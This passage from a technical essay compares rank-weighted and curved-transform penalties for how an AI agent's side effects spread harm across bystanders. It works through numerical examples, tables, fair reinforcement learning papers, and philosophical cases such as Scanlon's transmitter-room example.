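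Beckers and colleagues would set the default in this case at a cure. In another of their examples, the right default depends on what the patient is used to. Medication keeps the patient stable at a welfare of 0.5. Surgery restores full health (a welfare of 1) but may kill the patient (a welfare of 0). Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has lived with the medication for years and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.05.

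The default can also be the same for everyone, like a poverty line. Among people below the line, ranking by shortfall gives the same order as ranking by welfare. A common default would normally penalize the agent for poverty it did not cause. Beckers and colleagues limit this by measuring harm from the default or from the best outcome the agent could have brought about, whichever is lower. With a common default of 50, X has no loss at 90. If Y is at 4 and the agent could not have raised Y above 10, Y's loss is 6 rather than 46. The penalty then depends on harm the agent could have avoided, but still gives Y priority over X.

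### Fixed coefficients and the 2024 proposal

Caring coefficients can also protect particular people, as Alamdari and colleagues illustrate with a garden. The learner, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and each loses a point per step. Alice has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. The learner has a coefficient of 1 for itself and for Bob. With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, it walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it takes a longer path around. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path too.

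If Bob would otherwise walk through the garden, the fence saves Alice 20 points. At a coefficient of 1, that is less than the 50 lost by building it. At a coefficient of 10, the saving is worth 200 to the learner, which would build the fence even if Bob had to take 140 extra steps.

Each of these coefficients is attached to a particular person, so if the garden were Bob's, his loss of 20 would count only once and the learner would not build a fence. Rank weights instead put 3/4 on the larger of the two bystanders' losses and 1/4 on the smaller. Without a fence, the penalty is then 3/4 × 20 = 15, whoever owns the garden. With a fence that delays the other person by 4 steps, it is 3. The learner therefore builds the fence if the coefficient on the whole penalty is above 50/12 (about 4.2). If the fence delayed Bob by 140 steps, he would have the larger loss, and the penalty would rise to 105.

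Alamdari and colleagues' 2024 generalized Gini proposal would give larger coefficients to those with lower expected returns in the final state, which the learner's own actions affect. Their paper includes no experiment on the proposal, and no test of it seems to have appeared since, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Because expected returns are welfare levels, the proposal would encourage help as well as discourage harm. It could also give priority to someone who wasn't harmed. Suppose Bob starts 30 steps from the exit and Alice starts 5 steps from it. If someone tramples the flowers, Alice's return falls from −5 to −25, while Bob's stays at −30. Bob has the lowest return either way, so Alice's loss of 20 gets the weight 1/4 and lowers the GGF by only 5. If losses were ranked instead, hers would add 15 to the penalty.

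### When one person's ten is not another's

Returns depend on how long a task takes and on the units the designer chose for the rewards, and either can change who ranks first. Bob, for example, can have a long walk without being badly off.

Adding 200 to all of Y's welfare figures turns a fall from 10 to 4 into a fall from 210 to 204. Y's loss is still 6, but Y now seems better off than X, who has 90. Multiplying Y's original figures by 25 gives a fall from 250 to 100. This reverses both original rankings, so that Y comes first by loss and X comes first by welfare. Ranking losses therefore requires a common unit, while ranking welfare levels requires both a common unit and a common zero.

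People's choices cannot reveal the size of a loss or the welfare left behind. As *Policy Aggregation* (2024) points out, multiplying a person's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves their ordering of policies unchanged. The paper therefore puts everyone's returns on a scale from 0 to 1.

This kind of normalization could also put X and Y on a common scale. If X's welfare can range from 0 to 100 and Y's from 0 to 10, their losses become 0.1 and 0.6, and Y comes first in both rankings. But everyone's worst possible outcome then counts the same, so a loss of 1 could be a minute's delay for one person and the loss of a home for another. The range may also depend on what the agent can do. If the agent gains the ability to do something far worse to X, X's other normalized losses shrink. Alamdari and colleagues suggest normalizing through the caring coefficients, but add that the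 right values may be hard to determine.

*Policy Aggregation* goes further and adapts voting rules, which require only each person's ordering of the policies and so avoid comparing the size of one person's loss with another's. But an ordering doesn't show whether a loss is ruinous or trivial, and a penalty for concentrated harm depends most on that information.

A designer could also rank groups, because differences in scale between individuals partly cancel out in group averages if they are random. The 2024 paper allows for this by giving coefficients to subgroups as well as individuals. But an average can hide one member's large loss. If the five bystanders form one group, its average loss is 2 under plan A and also under plan B at s = 2.

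Beckers and colleagues instead add up everyone's harm, then add a fixed penalty if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by a set margin. In their motivating example, a policy harms 1,000 of 100,000 people by one unit each. They expect people to judge it differently if the 1,000 all come from one poor minority than if they were picked at random. The listed groups can also include every set of one to five people. With a margin of 5, only plan A incurs the penalty, because its victim loses 8 more than the average. At s = 3, any fixed penalty above 5 makes the agent choose plan B.

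This method still adds individual harms, so it needs a common unit. The designer also has to list the groups in advance, and the penalty stays the same however far a group is over the margin. If every available policy harms some listed group, the comparison depends only on the plain sum.

Some people may also have a stronger claim than others, for example because they pay for a better service. *Fair deep reinforcement learning with preferential treatment* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) extends fair reinforcement learning to such cases. Their workshop paper, *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions*, gives each user an importance weight as well as the usual rank weights. A user with four times the importance of another counts as four people with the same welfare.

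In one of the paper's examples, three users have welfare levels of 10, 5 and 15, and the first is four times as important as each of the others. Counting the first user four times gives the sorted list (5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 15). The rank weights of (3, 2, 1)/6 for three people become (3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1)/12 for six, which gives a score of 110/12, or about 9.17. (The paper misprints two intermediate values, but its final scores match this calculation.) The first user has 8/12 of the total weight. This share would be 10/12 if they were the worst off and 6/12 if they were the best off, so a user's weight depends on both importance and rank.

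Yu and colleagues tested this in three simulations and averaged the results over ten runs. The first simulated the conservation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, which naturally reach much higher densities. Raising the otters' importance from 0.1 to 0.9 increased their density and made the two species' densities more equal. At a simulated traffic junction, cars from the favored direction waited less, and so did cars from the opposite direction, because the two share green lights. In a simulated data center with 16 computers, one computer had five times the importance of each of the others. Bandwidth was still more equal among the other 15 than under standard training.

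The otter experiment also shows a limit of importance weights. Yu and colleagues argue that unequal weights may help there because the two species' densities may not be directly comparable. Importance weights can offset an error of scale, but they cannot correct the ranking, because counting otters more often does not change the densities that the rule sorts. If abalone were in trouble at a density that would be healthy for otters, the rule would still rank the otters as worse off whenever their density was lower.

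The designer also has to decide before training whose claims are stronger. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a limitation of the method, and of the one in *From Fair Solutions to Compromise Solutions in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Siddique and colleagues, 2024), where users also have different entitlements. A contract may settle the question for paying customers. Bystanders usually have no contract with the agent's owner, and a designer who gives them unequal importance is no longer impartial among them.

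## Rank weights and curved transforms applied to the same concentrated harm

Curved transforms, the main alternative to rank weights, need no sorting. With a function f, the formula is:

penalty = f(L₁) + f(L₂) + … + f(Lₙ)

Squaring is the simplest curved transform. Plan A, with losses of (10, 0, 0, 0, 0), then has a penalty of 100, and plan B, with five losses of 3, has a penalty of 45. An agent that minimizes the sum of squared losses therefore chooses plan B, as it does under Gini weights.

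Squaring also weights the losses, because it multiplies each person's loss by its own size. A rank weight depends only on the loss's position in the sorted list. Most of the differences between the two families come from this.

### Which way the curve has to bend

Suppose Ann loses a, Ben loses a smaller amount b, and the agent shifts a small amount e of Ann's loss to Ben. Ann's term falls by about e × f′(a) and Ben's rises by about e × f′(b), where f′ is the slope of f. The Pigou-Dalton principle requires the penalty to fall, so f must be steeper at larger losses, which makes it convex. If f squares each loss, the penalty falls by exactly 2e(a − b − e), which is positive as long as e is less than a − b.

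For welfare levels instead of losses, f has to be concave, so that an extra unit adds more to the score when it goes to someone badly off. Square roots and logarithms are concave, and a designer who knows them from work on welfare may reuse them on losses, where a concave f favors concentrated harm. At s = 3, the sum of square roots is √10 = 3.16 for plan A and 5 × √3 = 8.66 for plan B, so the agent puts all the harm on one person. It does so whenever s is above 0.4, so it would choose a loss of 10 for one person over a loss of half a unit for each of five people.

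*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* proves that power functions, which raise each number to an exponent p, satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle for welfare only if p is at most 1, and for losses only if p is at least 1. The plain sum, where p = 1, is the only one that satisfies it for both.

Subtracting each loss from a large constant gives positive numbers that behave like welfare. The curve then bends the right way, but the constant determines how much priority the worst off receive. If the designer subtracts losses from 10 and adds the square roots, the agent is indifferent between plans A and B at s = 3.6. If the constant is 100, it is indifferent at s = 2.04, almost the same as under the plain sum. The same paper shows that with every power mean (raise the numbers to the power p, average them, and take the p-th root), the ranking of plans approaches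 that of the plain average as the constant grows. A designer who picks a huge constant to rule out negative numbers therefore removes nearly all of the priority for the worst off.

### Where each rule switches between plans A and B

With squared losses, the agent is indifferent when 100 = 5s², or s = √20 ≈ 4.47. The table gives the corresponding threshold for other rules. Under each rule, the agent spreads the harm when s is below the threshold and concentrates it on one person when s is above it.

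| Rule | Value of s at which plans A and B tie | Total loss under plan B at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 10 |
| Gini weights | 3.6 | 18 |
| Squared losses | 4.47 | 22.4 |
| Halving weights | 5.16 | 25.8 |
| Cubed losses | 5.85 | 29.2 |
| Fourth powers | 6.69 | 33.4 |
| Maximin | 10 | 50 |

Rank weights and powers alternate down the list, so how strongly a penalty protects a lone victim depends far more on the specific weights or exponent than on the choice of family. An exponent of 1.58 gives the same tie as Gini weights, and an exponent of 2.43 gives the same tie as halving weights. In *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) define both families and note that each ranges from the plain average to the worst-off person.

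They explain the two ends with a game that resembles Harsanyi's argument. Someone designs a society, and an Angel decides which member the designer will become. If the Angel picks at random, the designer should aim for the best average, and if it always picks the worst-off member, the designer should follow maximin.

The order in the table holds only for this pair of plans. Suppose instead that the agent can reduce the victim's loss under plan A from 10 to 9 by harming one of the four people who lose nothing. With squared losses, it would impose a loss of up to 4.36 on that person, because 9² + 4.36² is about 10². With halving weights, it would impose at most 2, and with Gini weights at most 1.29. Squared losses therefore protect the victim more than halving weights do here, which reverses their order in the table.

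When one person bears all the harm, the next person harmed enters the sorted list in second place, where the halving weight is 8/31, while the first units of a loss add very little when squared. A designer comparing two penalties should therefore test them on the trade-offs the agent is likely to face.

### Exchange rates between two people

With rank weights, for small changes, the extra loss for one person that cancels out one unit less for another equals the ratio of the second person's weight to the first's. The size of the losses matters only for setting the order. The ratio can't exceed w₁/wₙ, which for five people is 9 with Gini weights and 16 with halving weights.

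Under a curved transform f, the exchange rate between losses of x and y is f′(x)/f′(y). For a power transform, f(x) = x^p, the rate is (x/y)^(p − 1), which depends on the ratio of the losses and equals x/y for squares. For an exponential transform, f(x) = e^(cx), it is e^(c(x − y)), which depends on their difference. The table shows the exchange rate between the largest and the smallest of five losses.

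| Losses | Gini weights | Halving weights | Squares | Exponential, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2, 10.1, 10, 9.9, 9.8 | 9 | 16 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 9 | 16 | 5 | 55 |
| 10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 9 | 16 | 500 | 147 |

In the first row, five people have lost almost the same amount, but an agent with Gini weights treats a unit of loss for one of them as nine times as important as a unit for another. This disparity does little harm in practice, because each person's weight stays the same only until the order of the losses changes. Adding 0.1 to the smallest loss brings it level with the next one up, whose weight is three times as large.

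The third row is harder to defend. One person has lost 10 and the others almost nothing, yet the exchange rate is the same as when everyone had lost about 10. *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions* (Araar and Duclos, 2001) quotes Ben Porath and Gilboa, who consider the main drawback of such measures to be that a transfer's effect depends on how incomes rank and not on how large they are. The sum of squares does depend on size. It falls by 18 when one unit is shifted from a loss of 10 to a loss of 0, but by only 2 when the unit is shifted to a loss of 8. A rule that ignores this gap misses a large part of what makes a harm concentrated.

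The fixed rate does give the other bystanders a guarantee, however. Under Gini weights with five people, the agent will never impose more than nine units of loss on one of them to spare another a single unit. With squared losses, there is no such limit, because the rate grows as the smaller loss shrinks. For someone who has lost nothing, the rate starts out infinite but falls as soon as they are harmed.

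Rank weights also make the exchange rate between two people's losses jump when they swap ranks. If Ann has lost 10 and Ben 9.99, with nobody else harmed, Gini weights make a unit of Ann's loss worth 9/7 = 1.29 units of Ben's. If Ben's loss is instead 10.01, the rate drops to 7/9 = 0.78. With squared losses, the rate stays within about 0.001 of 1 in both cases. The rank-weighted penalty itself doesn't jump, but an agent that can help only one of the two will choose based on a difference that may be measurement noise.

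### Errors in the losses

An agent has to estimate people's losses. Suppose the victim under plan A loses 10 but the agent estimates 11. The Gini-weighted penalty rises by w₁ = 0.36, which is the most that a unit error in one person's loss can add, because w₁ is the largest weight. The sum of squares rises by 21, about twice the loss. If the victim had lost 100, the same error would add 201.

This greatly overstates how sensitive squares are to error, because the sum of squares is in squared units. Dividing it by the number of people and taking the square root gives the power mean with p = 2, which ranks plans whose outcomes are certain in the same order as the sum of squares does. Plan A's power mean is 4.47, and the error raises it to 4.92. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* shows that for any exponent of at least 1, the power mean is off by no more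 than the largest error in any single loss.

The root also matters when the agent weighs harm against its task. Without it, the penalty is a sum of squares, so doubling every loss quadruples the penalty, and the agent gives up four times as much task reward to avoid the harm. Switching the records from hours to minutes multiplies the penalty by 3,600. With the root, the penalty is in the same units as the losses, so the caring coefficient keeps its meaning.

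On this common scale, the same number measures how strongly a penalty protects a lone victim and how sensitive it is to an error in one person's loss. Rank-weighted penalties and power means of losses are convex, and both double when every loss doubles, so a unit error in one person's loss can't change the penalty by more than the penalty for losses of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). That penalty is 0.2 for the average, 0.36 for Gini weights, 0.45 for squares, 0.52 for halving weights and 1 for maximin. Multiplied by 10, these are the values of s at which plans A and B tie. Stronger protection for a lone victim therefore makes the penalty more sensitive to mistakes about one person, whether the designer uses rank weights or power means.

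Exponential transforms are worse in this respect. The designer puts them on the same scale by averaging e^(cL) over the bystanders, taking the logarithm and dividing by c. With c = 0.5, plans A and B tie at s = 6.83, but raising the victim's loss from 10 to 11 raises the penalty by 0.98, nearly as much as under maximin.

If the errors come from sampling, more samples reduce them. *An Axiomatic Theory* gives the same error bound for every exponent of 1 or more. With losses between 0 and 10, five bystanders and 1,000 simulated outcomes for each, the estimated penalty is within about half a unit of its true value with 95% probability. The same bound applies to rank-weighted penalties, because their error is also no larger than the largest error in any single loss.

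The paper also trained a classifier to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year by minimizing the power mean of the prediction losses of five racial groups, with exponents p from 1 to 32. At p = 1, the classifier did poorly on small and marginalized groups. Raising p at first mainly helped the Black group, which made up 9.6% of the population and had high losses. Larger exponents sharply improved results for the Native American group, which had even higher losses but made up less than 1% of the population.

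Results on new data generally improved for these groups too, but the gap between training and test results widened as p rose, because groups with few samples had more influence on the classifier. The exponent works as intended here, and the wider gap is what the bound on errors would suggest. The groups in this experiment are not individual victims, though, and prediction losses are easier to measure than harm.

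### Changing the units or the baseline

A designer may want the choice between two plans to stay the same when every loss is multiplied by ten or increased by the same amount. The table shows how these changes affect the tie between plans A and B. In the middle column, the victim under plan A loses 100 instead of 10. In the last column, everyone loses a further 10 under both plans, and s is the part of plan B's loss above that 10.

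| Rule | Original tie | Losses ten times as large | 10 added to every loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini weights | 3.6 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Squares | 4.47 | 44.7 | 2.65 |
| Exponential, c = 0.1 | 2.95 | 83.9 | 2.95 |

Gini weights rank the plans the same way if every loss is multiplied by ten or increased by a constant. Squaring the losses also keeps the ranking the same when they are multiplied by ten, but adding a constant weakens the extra penalty on concentrated harm. With an exponential transform, adding 10 to every loss multiplies every term by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Multiplying every loss by ten, however, takes the exponential from mild protection to something close to maximin.

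Ebert (1997), in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, proves that these examples are typical. Among rules that add up a transformed income for each person, only the plain sum and exponential rules keep their ranking when everyone's income rises by the same amount. Only powers (including the plain sum) and logarithms keep it when everyone's income changes in proportion. Weighted sums of ranked incomes always keep their ranking under both changes.

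The importance of each test depends on the setting. Changing units does no harm under an exponential if the designer also converts c, which is a rate per unit of loss. But no single c suits a penalty that has to cover both minor delays and ruinous losses. Adding a constant corresponds to changing the baseline, for example from the world as it is to one in which everyone would have been 10 units better off. Squares then give the victim less priority, although the difference between the victim and the others is unchanged.

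Some people would say that this is correct, because one person's extra loss of 10 makes them twice as badly hit as the rest if everyone has already lost 10, but the only one hit if nobody has. Ebert notes that questionnaire studies have found no agreement. Some people judge inequality by ratios, others by differences, and some change their view with the level of income. In Ebert's account, rank weights have the advantage of being compatible with either view, so a designer can choose the weights first and leave this question open.

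### Several harms in a row

An agent may harm bystanders more than once. Araar and Duclos cite a result by Weymark that distinguishes rank weights from other inequality measures in such cases. When incomes come from several sources and two distributions differ in only one of them, Weymark's axiom requires that this source alone determine which distribution is more unequal. Of the inequality measures he considered, only the generalized Gini class satisfies the axiom.

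Similarly, rank-weighted penalties for losses add up as long as people stay in the same order. If an agent's first errand causes one of five bystanders to lose 5 units and its second causes the same person to lose another 5, the two Gini-weighted penalties are 1.8 each, which add up to 3.6, the penalty for a single loss of 10. With squared penalties, the two errands score 25 each, but the accumulated loss scores 100. An agent penalized this way after every errand could halve its total penalty for the same damage by splitting the loss into two equal parts. Splitting it into ten equal parts would reduce the penalty to a tenth.

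If the second errand hurts somebody else, the separate squared penalties add up to the penalty for the accumulated losses (25 + 25 = 50). The separate Gini penalties add up to 3.6, but the penalty for accumulated losses of (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) is 3.2. In both families, a designer who assesses each errand separately gives the agent no reason to avoid hurting the same person twice. To discourage that, the designer has to keep a running record of each person's losses and apply the rule to the record.

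### Why logarithms and the Nash product need positive welfare

Nash welfare is the product of everyone's welfare levels. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of those levels, so it belongs to the curved transforms. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses it as the standard example of a fair objective. In the paper's illustration, the plain sum ranks welfare levels of (10, 0) above (4, 4), while Nash welfare ranks (4, 4) higher because its product is 16 rather than 0.

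They also point out that if one person's welfare is measured on a scale ten times as large as everyone else's, every policy's product of welfares is ten times as large and the order of the policies stays the same. Nash welfare therefore doesn't require a common unit. Rank weights do, because they are only sure to preserve the order when everyone's scale changes by the same factor.

But the designer can't apply the product to losses. Plan A's losses multiply to 10 × 0 × 0 × 0 × 0 = 0, the lowest possible penalty, and so do those of any plan that leaves at least one person unharmed, however much the others lose. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because the logarithm of zero isn't finite. Reversing the signs doesn't help either, because two people with welfare levels of −10 have a product of 100, while two people at −1 have a product of 1, so the worse outcome scores higher. The product therefore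 can't be used in simple grids where agents lose a point for every step, because all returns there are negative.

The designer can use the welfare that people have left instead of their losses, provided it stays above zero. How much this protects the victim depends on everyone's starting welfare. Plans A and B tie at s = 2.09 if all five bystanders start at 100, at 2.59 if they start at 20, and at 4.19 if they start at 11. If they start at 10, plan A leaves the victim with nothing, so the product of everyone's remaining welfare is zero and the agent prefers plan B for any s below 10, as it would under maximin.

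This makes sense if zero welfare means ruin. If the designer chose the zero point arbitrarily, the amount of protection is arbitrary too.

Near zero, a small error in one group's average welfare can also cause a large error in the combined result. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* gives an example with two groups, one whose members all have a welfare of 1 and another whose members have either 1 or 0. Suppose that 1% of the second group have 1. Their average welfare is 0.01, and the square root of the product of the two averages is 0.1. A sample of 100 people from the second group has a 37% chance of including nobody with a welfare of 1, which would make the estimate of that square root zero. The same sample would change the plain average of the two groups from 0.505 to 0.5.

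Cousins and colleagues state more generally that, for power means of welfare with an exponent of at least 0 but less than 1, the error in the score can exceed any fixed multiple of the error in people's welfare.

### Rules that use both

A designer can also sort the losses, transform each one and then apply rank weights:

penalty = w₁f(L₁) + w₂f(L₂) + … + wₙf(Lₙ)

Araar and Duclos combined rank weights and a curved transform in a family of measures for incomes, with one parameter for each. If the rank parameter is 1, the weights are equal and only the curve matters. If it is 2, they are the Gini weights. If the curve parameter is 0, incomes enter unchanged. If it is 1, they enter as logarithms, which is why the family requires positive incomes. For losses, the natural counterpart of the curve is a power with an exponent of at least 1, which is defined at zero.

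With Gini weights applied to squared harms, plan A's penalty is 9/25 × 100 = 36 and plan B's is s². The plans tie at s = 6, compared with 3.6 for Gini weights alone and 4.47 for squares alone. For any rank weights combined with a power p, they tie at s = 10 × w₁^(1/p).

Combining rank weights with a curved transform addresses Ben Porath and Gilboa's objection, because the effect of shifting harm between two people now depends on the size of their losses as well as their order. The exchange rate between two people is the ratio of their weights multiplied by the ratio of the curve's slopes at their losses. For losses of (10, 8, 6, 4, 2), the weight ratio between the largest and smallest is 9 and the slope ratio is 5, so the exchange rate is 45. The combination also keeps drawbacks of both methods. The rate still jumps when two people swap ranks, and it no longer has an upper limit. Multiplying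 all losses by the same positive number preserves the ranking of plans, but adding a constant to them can change it.

Araar and Duclos prove that only their family satisfies a set of standard requirements. They assume that the score is a rank-weighted average of transformed incomes, then show which weights and curves are compatible with replication invariance, the Pigou-Dalton principle and a measure of inequality that stays the same when all incomes change by the same proportion. The proof therefore helps someone who has already decided to combine rank weights with a curved transform, but it is not a reason to combine them.

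Two parameters also take more work to set than one. A designer who decides that plans A and B should tie at s = 4.47 could use squares with equal weights, Gini weights with an exponent of 1.27, or no curve with a first weight of 0.447. To choose among them, the designer needs a second judgement, such as how much harm to an unharmed bystander would be acceptable to spare the victim one unit. That limit is 4.36 units for squares with equal weights and about 2.4 for Gini weights with an exponent of 1.27.

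## One large harm against many small ones

In 1998, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a case in which equipment falls on a man's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. The man, Jones, has a mashed hand and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can't free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, quotes Scanlon's question of whether the right choice depends on whether there are one million, five million or a hundred million viewers. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should not wait, no matter how many people are watching.

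Plans A and B can't show how a penalty handles this case, because they involve only five people. Suppose instead that there are n bystanders, including Jones. If the agent waits, Jones loses 10 and nobody else loses anything. If it cuts the broadcast, all n people lose 0.1. (In Scanlon's version a rescued Jones would lose nothing, but counting him keeps the arithmetic simple and changes the results by at most one person.)

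| Rule | Penalty for waiting | Penalty for cutting the broadcast | The small losses outweigh Jones's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 0.1n | above 100 people |
| Gini weights | 10(2n − 1)/n² | 0.1 | from 200 people |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 100/n | 0.1 | above 1,000 people |
| Squared losses | 100 | 0.01n | above 10,000 people |
| Halving weights | just over 5 | 0.1 | never |
| Maximin | 10 | 0.1 | never |

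Under any rank weights, a loss of 0.1 for everyone has a penalty of 0.1, and Jones's loss has a penalty of 10 × w₁. The small losses outweigh his when the first weight, w₁, is below 1/100. For Gini weights, setting (2n − 1)/n² equal to 1/100 gives n² − 200n + 100 = 0, or n ≈ 199.5, so the small losses outweigh his from n = 200. For the worst tenth, the first weight is 10/n, so they outweigh his when n is above 1,000. They never do under halving weights, where the first weight stays above one half, or under maximin, where it is always one.

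Compared with an unweighted sum, Gini weights only double the number of people needed to outweigh the one large harm. Drawing three people instead of two, as in the extended Gini functions, raises that number to about 300. With a million viewers, an agent using any of these weights leaves Jones where he is.

A curved transform can favor freeing Jones even when the audience is much larger. With an exponent p, the penalties tie when 10^p = n × 0.1^p, so n = 100^p. That is one million for cubes and a hundred million for fourth powers, which happen to be Scanlon's smallest and largest audiences. But for any fixed curve with f(0.1) above zero, n × f(0.1) eventually exceeds f(10) as the audience grows. Only a curve that ignores small losses altogether, for example by counting only the part of a loss above 1, gives Scanlon's answer for every audience. An agent with that penalty would always free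 Jones, but it would also have no reason to avoid cutting the broadcast when nobody was hurt.

### Shares of the population and places in the list

Gini weights and the mean of the worst tenth both assign weight to shares of the population. Under Gini weights, the worst-hit 1% of people always have 1.99% of the total weight. Jones has all of that weight if he is the worst-hit of 100 people, but among a million he shares it with 9,999 others.

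This follows from replication invariance, the principle that copying the whole population several times does not change which option is better. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, show that under some standard conditions a rank-weighted rule with this property must set its weights by population share, so that the k-th person's weight is F(k/n) − F((k − 1)/n) for some function F rising from 0 to 1. For Gini weights, F(x) = 2x − x², and for the worst tenth, F(x) is the smaller of 10x and 1. Jones's weight is F(1/n), which shrinks towards zero as the audience grows unless F jumps at zero.

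Before scaling, halving weights give the first person in the list a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on. These weights don't depend on the length of the list, and their total never reaches 2. Economists call such a rule rank-discounted utilitarianism when it ranks welfare levels from the lowest up. Each person's weight is β times the previous person's, and when the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the first approaches 1 − β in a large population.

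Therefore, if each viewer loses less than 10 × (1 − β), no audience is large enough to outweigh Jones's loss. For halving weights, this cut-off is 5. If each viewer loses 5.1, six viewers are enough to outweigh his loss.

When β is close to one, a tiny change in the size of the small losses near the cut-off can reverse the rule's ranking. At β = 1/1.01, a loss of 0.1 for everyone outweighs Jones's loss if there are at least 464 people, but a loss of 0.099 never does, however many people there are.

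Even when each place in the list has a fixed weight, many small losses can outweigh one large loss if the weights fall too slowly. The sum of the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit as people are added, so the first person's share of it shrinks toward zero. Losses of 0.1 each would then outweigh Jones's loss at about 10⁴³ people, which matters for the theory but is far more than any television audience.

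### Adding people who lose nothing

The number of unharmed bystanders also matters. Suppose an agent in a group of n people can make one person lose 10 or two people lose 5 each, and everyone else loses nothing either way. With Gini weights, the penalties are 10(2n − 1)/n² and 20(n − 1)/n², and the ratio of the first to the second is 1 + 1/(2(n − 1)). The table compares this ratio with those under other rules.

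| Bystanders | Gini weights | Mean of the worst tenth | Halving weights | Squared losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.125 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.056 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |

With two bystanders, the concentrated harm counts as 50% worse than the shared one under Gini weights. With a hundred, it counts as only 0.5% worse, because everyone harmed is near the top of a long list and has a weight close to 2/n. An agent using these weights then acts almost exactly as it would under the plain sum.

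Adding two bystanders who lose nothing under either plan can change the agent's choice. At s = 3, the agent chose plan B under Gini weights. With the bystanders included, the weights become (13, 11, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1)/49, and the penalties are 130/49 = 2.65 for plan A and 135/49 = 2.76 for plan B. The agent now chooses plan A, which puts all the harm on one person. With halving weights or squared losses, it still chooses plan B.

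The designer therefore has to decide who counts as a bystander before applying Gini weights. A delivery robot's list could cover the ten people on the pavement or everyone in the city, and only the short list gives a lone victim much protection.

If the agent counts only the people whom some available plan would affect, an option it would never take can change its choice between the other two. Suppose it gains a third option that would harm two new people and is so terrible that it would never take it. The list grows from five people to seven, and the agent switches from plan B to plan A.

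A longer list also weakens some penalties relative to the agent's task. When one person loses 10, increasing the list from 2 bystanders to 100 lowers the Gini-weighted penalty from 7.5 to 0.2 and the power mean with p = 2 from 7.07 to 1. To offset this with Gini weights, the designer would have to raise the caring coefficient roughly in proportion to the number of people on the list.

### Very large background populations

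In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove how such rules behave when a choice leaves nearly everyone unaffected. They rank people by welfare, so the unaffected can be anywhere in the ranking, whereas a ranking by loss always puts people who lose nothing at the bottom.

One of the rules they study takes total welfare and subtracts α times the average gap between two people, multiplied by the size of the population. For a fixed population, Gini weights correspond to α = 1/2, the upper edge of the range that Tarsney and Thomas allow. As the background population grows, the ranking of options approaches that of a curved transform. Apart from a constant, each affected person with welfare w contributes

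f(w) = w − 2α × (average distance between w and the welfare levels in the background)

At α = 1/2, the slope of f at w is twice the share of background people who are better off than w. An extra unit counts 2 for someone below the entire background, 1 for someone in the middle and 0 for someone above it. A designer who chooses Gini weights for a very large population has in effect chosen a curved transform, and the welfare of the unaffected background people determines its shape. If all of them are better off than everyone the agent might harm, each unit of harm counts 2, so the rule reduces to a plain sum. This is why the ratio in the table falls towards 1.

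When rank weights level off at a positive value, a large background population of unaffected people also makes the weighted total rank options as the plain sum does. Tarsney and Thomas prove this for cases in which no affected person is worse off than the worst-off background person. The background population pushes the affected people far down the list, where all weights are nearly equal.

Geometric weights go to the opposite extreme. When the number of people is the same under both options, the ranking approaches leximin. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, N background people have a welfare of 100. The first option leaves two affected people at 99 each, and the second leaves one of them at 98 and the other at 1,000. If N is large enough, the rule ranks the first option higher. Ten background people are enough if the weights halve at each rank. One unit for the worse-off person then outweighs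 901 units for the other, because each person ranked between them halves the better-off person's weight.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations are enormous. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, and a very conservative count of past mammals exceeds 10¹⁷. They object to the reply that an agent should ignore everyone it can no longer affect. In their example, two agents follow the same averaging rule but act at different times. Each counts only the people still in its future, and together they bring about an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have reached. The designer of a side-effect penalty can fix the list of bystanders, but two agents with different lists could face the same kind of conflict.

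### Why no rule keeps every principle

Scanlon's judgment conflicts with other principles that also seem modest. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) shows that four principles together imply maximin: Scanlon's judgment that tiny gains for many well-off people can't justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off, replication invariance, the Pigou-Dalton principle, and a weak Pareto principle (a change is an improvement if it makes everyone better off). Maximin gives the worst-off person full priority, even when a tiny gain for them means a substantial sacrifice for any number of others.

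An example shows how the conflict arises. One poor person has a welfare of 10, and nine rich people have 100 each. Suppose we accept these two judgments:

- In this group, it is acceptable for the poor person to lose 1 if each of the rich gains 2.
- It is acceptable to take 0.5 from every rich person, however many there are, to give one poor person 5.

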